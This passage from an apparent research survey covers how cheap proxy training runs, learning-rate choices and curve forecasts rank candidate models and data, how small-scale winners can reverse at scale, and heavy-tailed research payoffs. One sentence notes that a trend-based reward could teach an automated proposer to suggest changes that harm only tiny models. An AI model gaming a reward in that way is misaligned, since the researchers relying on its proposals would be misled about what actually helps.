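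Partial training worked well in *Accel-NASBench* (2024), which searched for a shortened training scheme that ranked a sample of networks in nearly the same order as full training, then confirmed the agreement on further networks. *Rankitect* (2023) tested weight sharing on Meta's ranking models. Shared weights ranked candidates better than short runs from scratch only until the runs reached about 200 million examples, under 1% of the full 28 billion. After that the advantage disappeared, probably because inherited weights are a worse starting point for some candidates than for others. *Rankitect* used early stopping for its own search.

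Zero-cost proxies have mostly ranked networks no better than simple counts of operations or parameters. On 100 networks from one family in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, the number of arithmetic operations had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with accuracy, higher than any of the more elaborate proxies tested, two of which had negative correlations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, conclude that no single proxy reliably beats the parameter count both in families where networks differ in size and in families where they differ in wiring. Counts rank candidates well when larger networks are more accurate, but they can't distinguish between candidates of the same size.

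Briefly training a few of the networks can improve rankings based on zero-cost scores. Yang and colleagues combine five such scores, train about 6% of the networks for a few epochs (passes through the data), and use the early training curves to correct the ranking of the whole family. This takes about 1% of the full training budget. In four families of image networks, the corrected rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.72 to 0.95 with the true rankings. On one task in NAS-Bench-201, the best network they found had an accuracy of 73.32%, compared with 73.37% for the best in the family. However, both the zero-cost scores and the correction were weak on a family of recurrent networks for language.

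*ZAPS* (2026) gives every method the same number of full training runs. For a zero-cost ranking, those runs must go to its top candidates. This shows how good the chosen network is, which rank correlation alone would not.

### Ranking pretraining data with small language models

The largest open test of small training runs for language models compares collections of pretraining text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds. Training took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours. The models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, except that the second and third seeds stopped early at the smaller sizes. For each pair of collections, the true winner was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three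 seeds.

Ranking the collections with models of 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%. Each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Stopping a larger model early ranked the collections as well as fully training a smaller one with the same compute. Some of the errors come from noise in the target ranking, since the scores of repeated runs at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some collections.

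The alternative is to train several sizes on each collection, fit a curve (a scaling law) and extrapolate it to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. Their standard version was off by 3.1 percentage points on average when predicting accuracy at the target size, which is enough to reverse the order of two collections of similar quality. A fitted curve can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't, but in these tests that advantage didn't make up for the errors in the fit.

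The reliability of the rankings depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, ranked collections consistently with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was uninformative until the models reached the target size and were partway through training. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer in the small runs raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from about chance to 80%. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks unless Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the large models by probability. The 90% that Heineman and colleagues reported for mathematics with bits per byte may likewise reflect agreement on probabilities rather than accuracy.

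### Why a low learning rate improves the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every collection at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that a company would tune the settings for whichever collection it chose, so the right target is each collection's performance at its own best settings. They trained more than 20,000 models on 23 collections to test how well small runs with fixed settings predict that performance.

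With the usual learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the small models' ranking and the tuned large models' ranking was below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. If the scores are normally distributed, this raises decision accuracy from under 78% to about 88%. Choosing one or a few collections using the usual rates could also lead to a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available. That difference is over twice the gain from the best recipe in Si and colleagues' pretraining search, though the models and text were different.

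The explanation starts from one training step. With learning rate $\eta$, a step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top} H\,\nabla\ell,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient on the training text, $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the validation text, and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The term with $\eta$ is large when learning from the training text also improves predictions on the validation text, so it measures how useful the collection is. The term with $\eta^2$ measures how much the step overshoots. At ordinary learning rates the overshoot can outweigh a difference in usefulness and reverse two collections. Dividing the learning rate by 100 divides the useful term by 100 and the overshoot by 10,000, so usefulness decides the order.

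A small change in learning rate can reverse the result of the usual comparison between two text collections. At one ordinary learning rate, DCLM, a widely used web collection, gave a lower loss than a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text, but the stricter version gave the lower loss at a slightly higher rate. Learning rate affected the rankings more than batch size, weight decay or the amount of text per parameter.

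Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times below the usual ones. Most of the support for using such tiny rates comes from two observed correlations. A model's loss at a tiny learning rate predicts its loss after full tuning, and rankings at tiny learning rates hardly change with model size. The formal proof covers only a simplified kind of network, and what happens in a single training step doesn't prove anything about a whole run.

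The method may look better in these tests than it would elsewhere. Ten of the 23 collections were variations on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and the main validation text also came from the Pile. A measure of similarity to the validation text should do well there. The method also probably works only for choosing data. Optimizers differ mainly in how they handle curvature and large steps, and a tiny learning rate removes both from the comparison.

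### Forecasting the rest of a run

An experimenter can rank candidates by their predicted final loss instead of their current loss. A candidate that is behind but will end ahead has a curve that falls faster than its rivals' before it overtakes them, so a good forecast might keep it from being dropped early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of the curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked for the rest. They measured skill as 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the error of repeating the last observed value, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and one no better than repeating that value scores 0.

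| Curves | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Curves from reinforcement learning runs | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Mixed runs by outside users, with sparse logs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, a program given no information about the experiment does nearly as well as a language model. Reading the description and code helped mainly in reinforcement learning, where it accounted for about a third of the best model's lead. Showing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. No method reliably identified runs that would fail. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of the failures.

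They then tested whether the forecasts could be used to decide which runs to continue. In each of ten pretraining sweeps (sets of runs that differ in a few settings), they continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its sweep was at most 1% of the sweep's range. To do as well by continuing the runs that were ahead 20% of the way through, they had to keep a quarter or a half of the runs, so the forecasts saved 34% of the compute in one group of sweeps and 43% in the other. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than continuing the current leaders. Forecasting skill was also only weakly related to compute saved, because an error shared by all the forecasts in a sweep lowers skill without changing the order of the runs.

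Some changes do not show up in the early curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that stops updating the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) after step 150, which was later than the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs correctly, while picking the run that was ahead in the observed part was right 46% of the time. However, the 36 pairs repeat one change across different learning rates, schedules and seeds, so knowing that freezing embeddings early does harm is enough to order them all correctly. For pairs that differed in how the learning rate fell at the end of training, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

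### Training a model to extrapolate from cheap runs

The best settings often change with size, so copying the winner of a cheap search can fail even if the search was accurate. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, trained small language models to predict this change. The model sees the best settings from cheaper experiments, proposes up to five settings for a more expensive one, and receives the recorded result of each. If the $T$ proposals are valid and all different, the reward is

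$$-\frac{y_{\text{best}}-\bar y}{y_{\text{best}}-y_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $\bar y$ is their average performance. This is the average regret on a scale from 0 to 1, with a minus sign. Repeated or invalid proposals get −1. Averaging over all the proposals rewards consistently good choices more than a single lucky one.

In training, the examples come from low-cost runs and the reward from medium-cost runs. In testing, the examples come from medium-cost runs and the targets are high-cost runs. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting how the best settings change from one scale to the next, a signal that a judge trained only on the winners of small runs doesn't get.

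On four tasks (network shape, pretraining settings, reinforcement learning settings and data mixtures), average regret fell from 0.247 before training to 0.035 after. On the two tasks where cheap and expensive runs shared the same options, the trained model did better than reusing the best settings from the cheap runs. Before training, the model reasoned that more text calls for a higher learning rate and chose the highest one available. After training, it also considered that larger models need lower rates.

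The range of extrapolation was modest. In the pretraining task, the test models were no larger than the biggest training model. Only the amount of text exceeded the training range, rising from at most 8 billion tokens to between 20 and 100 billion. For data mixtures, model size rose from 3 billion parameters to 7 billion. When Guo and colleagues trained the model only on experiments whose best setting was the worst one at test time, its regret rose, then fell again once they added less misleading experiments.

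### Which choices cheap runs rank well

The table compares four kinds of low-compute run. It shows the compute used by one run of each kind as a share of the compute used by one run at the target scale.

| Choice | Cheap run | Cost per candidate | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks (*Accel-NASBench*) | Shortened training | 18% | 96% |
| Ranking models (*Rankitect*) | First 3 of 28 billion examples | 11% | 90% |
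| Pretraining text, fixed settings (Magnusson and colleagues) | 150 million parameters for a target of 1 billion | 1.9% | 80% |
| Pretraining text, tuned target (Wang and colleagues) | 125 million parameters at a tiny learning rate, same target size | 1.6% | about 90% |

The last figure is converted from a Spearman correlation above 0.95, assuming normally distributed scores. The rows don't show which method is better, because candidates that differ a lot are easier to order. A proxy that orders 80% of pairs of text collections correctly might do little better than chance on small changes to one recipe.

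Small tests save a lot of compute when choosing between data collections. Testing 25 collections, each with 1.9% of the compute of a target run, takes about half as much compute as one target run. If scores are normally distributed, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between small-test and full-size scores. The collection that scores best in the small tests is then on average 0.4 standard deviations worse than the true best, compared with 2.0 for a random choice. Training the top three collections at full size would reduce this gap further and bring the total compute to 3.5 target runs, compared with 25 for training every collection at full size.

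Low-compute runs are poorly suited to ranking learning rates and similar settings directly, because the best values change with scale. A laboratory needs runs at several sizes to learn how they change. Low-compute runs are also weak where small models score near chance, as on hard mathematics, and where rewards are noisy. An early-stopped run can't rank changes that take effect only near the end of training. A smaller model trained to completion is a better proxy for those changes because it at least goes through every stage of training.

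## Bias towards ideas that win at small scale

Decision accuracy measures how often proxy runs rank two ideas correctly, but not whether the errors are systematic. If small runs regularly overrate one recognisable kind of idea, a judge trained on their results learns to overrate it too. Running more seeds only makes the judge more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Two curves that cross

A language model's loss falls towards a floor as training compute grows, because no model can predict text perfectly. The distance from that floor is the excess loss, and it often follows a power law in compute. Suppose that ideas A and B lead to excess losses of

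$$L_A(C) = C^{-0.10}, \qquad L_B(C) = 1.05\,C^{-0.11},$$

where $C$ is the compute of a run in units of the proxy budget. B starts out 5% worse and improves slightly faster. The curves cross where $C^{0.01} = 1.05$, which gives $C = 1.05^{100} \approx 131$.

| Compute, in proxy budgets | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5.0% worse |
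| 10 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 2.6% worse |
| 131 | 0.614 | 0.614 | equal |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 2.0% better |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.381 | 4.2% better |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.230 | 8.5% better |

B needs 56% more compute than A to reach the same loss at the proxy budget, but 56% less at a million times that budget. A reward based on runs of up to 10 times the proxy budget will always favor A.

Suppose changing the seed shifts the excess loss by 2% (one standard deviation). If a researcher runs each idea once at 10 proxy budgets, B wins 18% of the time. With four runs per idea it wins 3% of the time, and with 16 runs it almost never wins. Training a judge on thousands of similar pairs has the same effect as adding seeds.

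The crossing point is also hard to predict because it depends on a tiny difference between the exponents. If that difference were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the curves would cross at 11 times the proxy budget. If it were 0.005, they would cross at 17,000 times the proxy budget. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) calls such reversals scaling-law crossovers. It presents three, explains two and leaves the third as an open question.

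### Which ideas look better in small runs

An assumption built into a network can replace data. Convolutional networks, for example, process every part of an image in the same way, so they don't have to learn to do so from examples. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared image networks by how well their activity matched recordings from primate brains. Convolutional networks matched fairly well even before training, while more flexible networks needed much more data to reach the same level. With enough data, the differences shrank. The same mechanism would make built-in assumptions look better in a small run than they would at scale, although matching brain activity isn't the same as lowering a loss.

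Proxy runs with a time limit favour fast early learning. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents improved a small language model in training runs limited to 300 seconds. One accepted change removed one of the network's eight layers, which cut the parameters from 94 million to 87 million. The faster model completed 14% more training steps and reached a slightly lower loss. In a run of several weeks, losing the layer would probably hurt more than the extra steps would help. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) goes further and judges each generated architecture only by its accuracy after the first pass through the data.

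Some gains come from settings that suit only one model size. In nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, a batch size tuned on 12-layer models turned out to be too small for 26-layer models. The project's rules therefore require that any improvement work at different depths.

Regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, helps most when the network is large relative to the data. Its benefit will therefore look too large in a proxy run that repeats a small amount of text to save compute, if the target run has plenty of fresh text. It may look too small in a proxy run that uses a smaller network than the target run.

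Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) report an example of the second case in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. Their agent spent about ten weeks improving an image classifier, one change at a time. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes of images, the agent improved the accuracy of a 5.8-million-parameter network by removing three kinds of regularisation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, all three were useful in a 22-million-parameter network.

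| Technique | Effect of using it, CIFAR-10 | Effect of using it, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (less certain training labels) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (randomly skipping parts of the network) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

The dataset changed together with the network, so size may not be the main cause. The agent also never proposed measuring how much its results varied between seeds, so the smaller effects could be noise. Still, it reused its old settings on the new problem without checking them, and started retesting them only after the researchers told it to retune.

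Small runs underrate ideas that require abilities small models lack. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on its small models, though they might work on more capable ones. *AutoSFT* (2026), in which agents select fine-tuning data for a model of 1.7 billion parameters, notes that examples of a skill this model can't learn may be valuable to a larger one. Small runs also underrate ideas that help only in wide networks or late in training.

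### Architectures that changed places

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture could change with size. One of the ten, the Evolved Transformer, was found by an automated search. The table shows the pretraining loss of three architectures at five nominal sizes.

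| Architecture | Tiny (16M) | Small (60M) | Base (223M) | Large (738M) | XL (2.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated units | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |

The sizes in the table are those of the standard Transformer, and the other two models differ somewhat. The Evolved Transformer beat the standard Transformer only at the smallest size, by 0.02 and with 8% more compute, and was 0.06 behind at the largest. Such a small lead is weak evidence that the ranking really changes with size. All models used the same optimizer and number of steps, so unequal tuning could explain some of the differences.

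The Performer, which replaces attention with a faster approximation, shows a clearer difference in scaling. From the base to the large size, its loss fell by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard Transformer. But it already did worse than the Transformer at the smallest size, so a researcher using only small runs would have rejected it anyway.

Gated units, which let one part of a layer control how much of another part passes through, show the danger of trusting these trends too much. Their lead disappeared at the largest size, and Tay and colleagues fitted a slightly worse slope for them than for the standard Transformer. A reward for steep slopes would have penalized them, yet a version of them is now standard in language models.

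### Improvements that grew with compute

Scale mismatch can also distort the size of a gain without changing the ranking. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformers with LSTMs, the earlier recurrent networks, by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a fairly high loss and 29 times less at a lower loss, which takes more training to reach.

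Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, where moving to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data gives another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct. The figures depend on a long extrapolation, because none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better tuning might improve how LSTMs scale.

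A reward from small runs would still have chosen the Transformer. Its gain was 7.9-fold, while no other change tested at small scale reached twofold. The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data is a better example of what small runs can miss. Kaplan and colleagues published the older rule in 2020, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small models it was based on. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the old and new rules are about equally efficient, so a comparison there would have shown almost no benefit from the new rule.

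Most changes since 2017 seem to help equally at every size. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them together (the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), the loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate as before. Opposite effects could have cancelled out, but the result suggests that small runs are a reasonable test of such components. Scale mismatch is a greater risk for new architectures and for rules about how to scale.

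*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why past advances worked best at large scale. Researchers may have found them because they were scaling up and looking for methods that suited larger budgets. If so, automated research rewarded on small runs could instead favor methods that work best at small scale.

### Do automatically found methods carry over?

Karpathy's own experiment is the clearest success. Fortune (2026) reported that his coding agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger, though still fairly small, model by 11%, but we can't tell from that total how many of the 20 still helped.

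Some small-scale findings have been used in much larger models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of Muon, an optimizer that came out of the nanoGPT speedrun and was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Muon was useful to the laboratories that trained them even though one careful benchmark had measured its speedup at only 1.1× for models of 1.2 billion parameters. But Muon is one well-known success, and many other speedrun tricks were never used in a large model.

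The agents of Wen, Qiu and colleagues looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They developed their methods on data about which chat answers people prefer. The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. It failed on code because it relies on the larger model's untrained judgment, which was much weaker there.

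Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a method that had closed 78% of the performance gap in the small experiments and tested it at production scale. With Claude Sonnet 4 and a different set of chat preferences, it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The method needs the untrained model to have clear preferences between answers, and the model's preferences on this data were too weak. The researchers suspect they asked the model for its preferences in the wrong way. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the failure can't be attributed to scale alone.

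Many automated systems haven't been tested this way. *Athanor* (2026), whose agents developed a training recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model, did not test larger models. *LLMZero* (2026) reports gains of 31 to 40 percentage points for models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but it seems to have repeated its search at each size. The gains therefore support the search method, but provide little evidence about whether a recipe found at one size works at another.

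A transfer test that includes only the winner of the small runs can show that those runs overrated an idea, but not that they underrated one. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* searches with models of about 150 million parameters and scales up only the best candidate, to 1.3 billion parameters and nearly 60 times the compute. Even if that candidate does well, an idea like B, which lost the small comparison, never gets a large run, so nobody learns that it would have won.

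### Rewarding the trend over several sizes

A laboratory could run every idea at two sizes and reward the predicted result at the target scale. Let $g(C) = \ln(L_B/L_A)$, which is a straight line in $\log C$ for the two curves above. Runs at 1 and 10 proxy budgets then predict the comparison at 10,000:

$$g(10^4) = 4\,g(10) - 3\,g(1) = 4(0.0258) - 3(0.0488) = -0.043.$$

The negative sign correctly shows that B will win. The extra run only raises the compute per idea from 10 proxy budgets to 11, but the extrapolation multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$. With a seed standard deviation of 2%, one run of each idea at each size gives the right order 62% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 29 runs at each size, or 319 proxy budgets per idea, which is still far less than the 10,000 for one run at the target.

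Running more seeds won't remove every error in a fit to real curves. The loss floor is unknown, the line may bend, and bad tuning at one size tilts the whole fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that sizes near the middle of the range influence the prediction least, so they need the least tuning. It estimates that the error from random tuning shrinks as $M^{-2/\gamma}$, where $M$ is the number of settings tried and $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters. With four hyperparameters, halving the error takes four times as many settings.

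Better formulas help predict results at large scale. *Skaling* (2026) predicted 112 expensive runs from cheaper ones with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of the widely used Chinchilla formula. But if the loss floor is 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues used, a 0.6% error at 10,000 times the proxy budget is 0.014, nearly as large as the 0.017 gap between A and B. Errors that both ideas share would cancel. In *DataDecide*, extrapolating from several sizes did not beat ranking at a single size for the same compute.

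Fitted curves can also predict crossings that don't appear in experiments. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) fitted a formula to models trained in two stages. The formula predicts that a longer first stage eventually becomes a disadvantage, but the experiments did not clearly show this.

A trend reward could also teach a proposer to suggest changes that harm only tiny models. The smallest run has a negative weight in the prediction, so an idea that raises the loss at that size by 1%, and changes nothing else, appears about 3% better at the target. Testing a third size would show that the trend is not a straight line, but would require another set of runs.

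The system in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) saves compute by testing new architectures at increasing sizes, from 14 million to 350 million parameters, and training fewer of them at each step up. This catches ideas that stop working as models grow, but ideas like B are still likely to be dropped at the smallest size.

### Scaling rules, the target scale and large runs

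A scale-aware parameterisation such as μP (maximal update parameterisation) sets a network's starting weights and learning rates according to its width, so that the best learning rate for a narrow network is close to the best one for a wide network. This mainly removes the part of the scale error that comes from tuning at the wrong size. When researchers used explicit scaling rules for Muon, its speedup stayed at around 1.4× as models grew. μP can't help with A and B if both curves already assume the best settings at every size.

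Using μP takes some code changes and one thorough hyperparameter search on a small model, so it needs little compute per idea. Most of the effort goes into working out the scaling rules, because an idea that changes the architecture may need new ones. *Loop-μP* (2026), for instance, covers transferring hyperparameters in looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times. Rules for scaling width also don't determine the batch size or the length of training.

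Tuning separately at every size avoids the need for rules but takes much more compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) searched for good settings at each combination of model size and data. With this tuning, an extra training objective that acts as a regulariser lowered the loss for models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the small-scale gain held up in this case.

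Another option is to tell the judge the target scale, so that it predicts the gain of idea $x$ at compute $C$ and can rank A first for small runs and B first for large ones. This adds almost no compute, but it requires recording the size of every experiment. If all the recorded runs used between 1 and 10 proxy budgets, the data doesn't show the judge what happens at 10,000. Guo and colleagues trained a model to choose settings for more expensive runs, and it could learn how the best settings change with scale because its training data contained results at different scales.

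Historical records are biased because laboratories mostly scale up ideas that did well in small runs. A judge trained on these records may wrongly learn that a large target scale makes ideas succeed.

Occasional large runs can correct the judge directly if the laboratory picks some of the ideas for them at random, including ones that lost at small scale. For each kind of idea, the average difference between the large-run gain and the small-run gain estimates the bias. If that difference varies between ideas with a standard deviation of 1 point, ten large runs estimate its average to within about 0.3 points. At 1,000 proxy budgets each, those ten runs use as much compute as 10,000 proxy runs, and they correct the judge for only one kind of idea. Smaller checks use less compute, but for A and B, any run below 131 proxy budgets would still have ranked them in the wrong order.

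## Rare breakthroughs and heavy-tailed payoffs

Ten large runs are enough to estimate an average only if no single idea dominates it, and research may not work like that. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme values carry much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where an idea's value $V$ exceeds $v$ with probability

$$P(V>v) = \left(\frac{v_0}{v}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } v \ge v_0.$$

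Here $v_0$ is the smallest possible value and $\alpha$ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the top fraction $q$ of ideas holds a share $q^{1-1/\alpha}$ of the total value. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the top 1% of ideas holds $0.01^{1/6} = 46\%$ of the value. A laboratory that tests 100 random ideas has a $0.99^{100} = 37\%$ chance of missing the top 1% entirely.

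The average idea is worth $6v_0$ in this example, but batches that miss the top 1% average only about $3.2v_0$. Larger batches improve the estimate slowly. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, and the typical error of an average over $n$ ideas shrinks as $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$, here $n^{-1/6}$, instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many ideas instead of four times. But testing more ideas raises the value of the best one much more than it does with normal payoffs. Ten times as many ideas multiplies that value by about 6.8, whereas the best of 1,000 normal draws is only 0.7 standard deviations above the best of 100.

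### What a judge learns about the tail

Squared error works poorly for training a judge on such payoffs because squaring makes the tail heavier. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the largest squared payoff in a big training set makes up over 40% of the sum of all the squares on average, however many ideas the set contains. The fit then depends heavily on one or two ideas, and another training set would produce a different judge.

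Training on pairwise wins avoids this by discarding the size of each win. Only about 2% of random pairs include an idea from the top 1%. A judge that guessed on these pairs and ordered all the others correctly would be right 99% of the time, even though it had learned nothing about the ideas that account for 46% of the value. Weighting each pair by the size of the gap would restore this information, but a few pairs would then dominate the training, as with squared error.

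### Evidence on research payoffs

The best measurements of the tail come from A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, developed a theory of experimenting with heavy-tailed payoffs and applied it to Microsoft's search engine Bing. Their 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, covers 1,466 experiments with an average of 19 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most changes hardly affected it, but the largest measured gain was 24 standard deviations above the average. After allowing for noise, Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail index of 1.15 for this metric and between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-run metrics.

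The estimates for two long-run measures of user engagement were 4.0 and 3.8, which means much thinner tails. A change that looks like a breakthrough on a quick metric may therefore not be one on the metric the company cares about. But the long-run estimates are weak evidence, because the results on one of those metrics varied about as much as they would from noise alone.

In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) review earlier studies that also found heavy tails in data from Facebook and eBay. Georgiev (2024), in *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation*, puts the median effect of online changes at about zero, with a long, thin positive tail. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fit a normal distribution to each of three experimentation programs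 at Netflix. A normal distribution cannot represent a heavy tail, even if the data have one.

Evidence from machine learning is thinner. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes accounted for 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. This fits a heavy tail, but there are too few changes to estimate one. By contrast, when Karpathy's agent adjusted a single training recipe, the 20 changes it found cut training time by only 11% in total.

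In small automated experiments, the long tail of results may be on the failure side. The table shows validation losses from the pretraining search by Si and colleagues, where lower is better and the baseline's loss was 3.255.

| Model proposing ideas | New settings, average | New settings, best | New algorithms, average | New algorithms, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
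| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

GPT-5's best algorithmic idea lowered the loss by 0.085, but its average algorithmic idea raised it by 0.639, probably because some changes ruin training without crashing it. Such changes can raise the loss by several points, whereas improvements are limited by the lowest achievable loss. A judge trained on these results mostly learns to recognise harmful changes. If a few ideas are extremely valuable, much of that value would have to come from later use at larger scale, which these scores do not measure.

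### Many small tests or a few large ones

In the model by Azevedo and colleagues, a company has a fixed number of users to divide among tests of its ideas. Testing an idea on $n$ users gives a result with variance $\sigma^2/n$ around the true effect, as averaging $n$ training runs does. The company then adopts every idea whose expected effect, given its result, is positive. The average idea is slightly harmful, so the company gains nothing from an idea it hasn't tested.

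A rough calculation shows when small tests are better. Suppose the company adopts only ideas that score at least 5 standard errors above the average. It will catch nearly every idea with a true effect $\delta$ of more than 7 standard errors. If the tail follows a power law with index $\alpha$, the value of testing one idea is roughly proportional to

$$f(n) \propto \int_{7\sigma/\sqrt{n}}^{\infty} \delta\cdot\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\,d\delta \;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}.$$

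$N$ users are enough for $N/n$ tests of $n$ users each, so the total value is proportional to $n^{(\alpha-3)/2}$. Making tests smaller therefore raises the total value when $\alpha$ is below 3 and lowers it when $\alpha$ is above 3. With $\alpha = 1.2$, testing ten times as many ideas with a tenth of the users per test multiplies the total value by 7.9. With $\alpha = 4$, the same change cuts it by two thirds. The formula holds only for small tests, because returns to test size eventually diminish for any $\alpha$.

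Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a Bing test with 1 million users has 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by 18.5%, assuming the extra ideas are as good as the current ones. They warn against applying these figures to other products.

Many small tests can also be best when tails are thin, if the budget is large enough. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of a test when true effects are normally distributed. In its example, the average idea lowers revenue by 5%, the standard deviation across ideas is 5 points, and the noise in a test on one business unit, such as a shop, has a standard deviation of 30 points. By the formula, with 100 units available, ten tests on 10 units each are worth 0.13% of revenue in total, and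 one test on all 100 is worth 0.26%. With 1,000 units, ten tests on 100 each are worth 2.6%, and one test on all 1,000 is worth 0.4%. A test has to be large enough for a good result to outweigh the expectation that the idea does harm, and beyond that size it is better to use extra units to test another idea.

Sudijono and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Netflix. If tests and new ideas cost nothing, and the company has 250 million users to divide among the tests, it should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it does. In some of their simulated cases, adopting only results that pass a 5% significance test could forgo nearly 80% of the achievable gains.

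The argument depends on two assumptions that may not hold in machine learning. The first is that the company can adopt all of its good ideas and add up their effects, but changes to one training recipe often overlap or conflict. The second is that a smaller test only adds noise, but training a smaller model can also change the true gain. The argument therefore supports running fewer seeds per idea, but not necessarily using smaller models.

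### How much to shrink an extreme result

If true gains are normally distributed, the best correction for luck shrinks every lead by the same fraction. With a heavy tail, an extreme result is more likely to be a real breakthrough, so it should be shrunk less, while modest results should be shrunk more. Azevedo and colleagues illustrate this with a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, using parameters close to those for Bing. The table compares it with a normal distribution of similar spread. The true effects, in percentage points, are derived from their published adoption thresholds and parameters.

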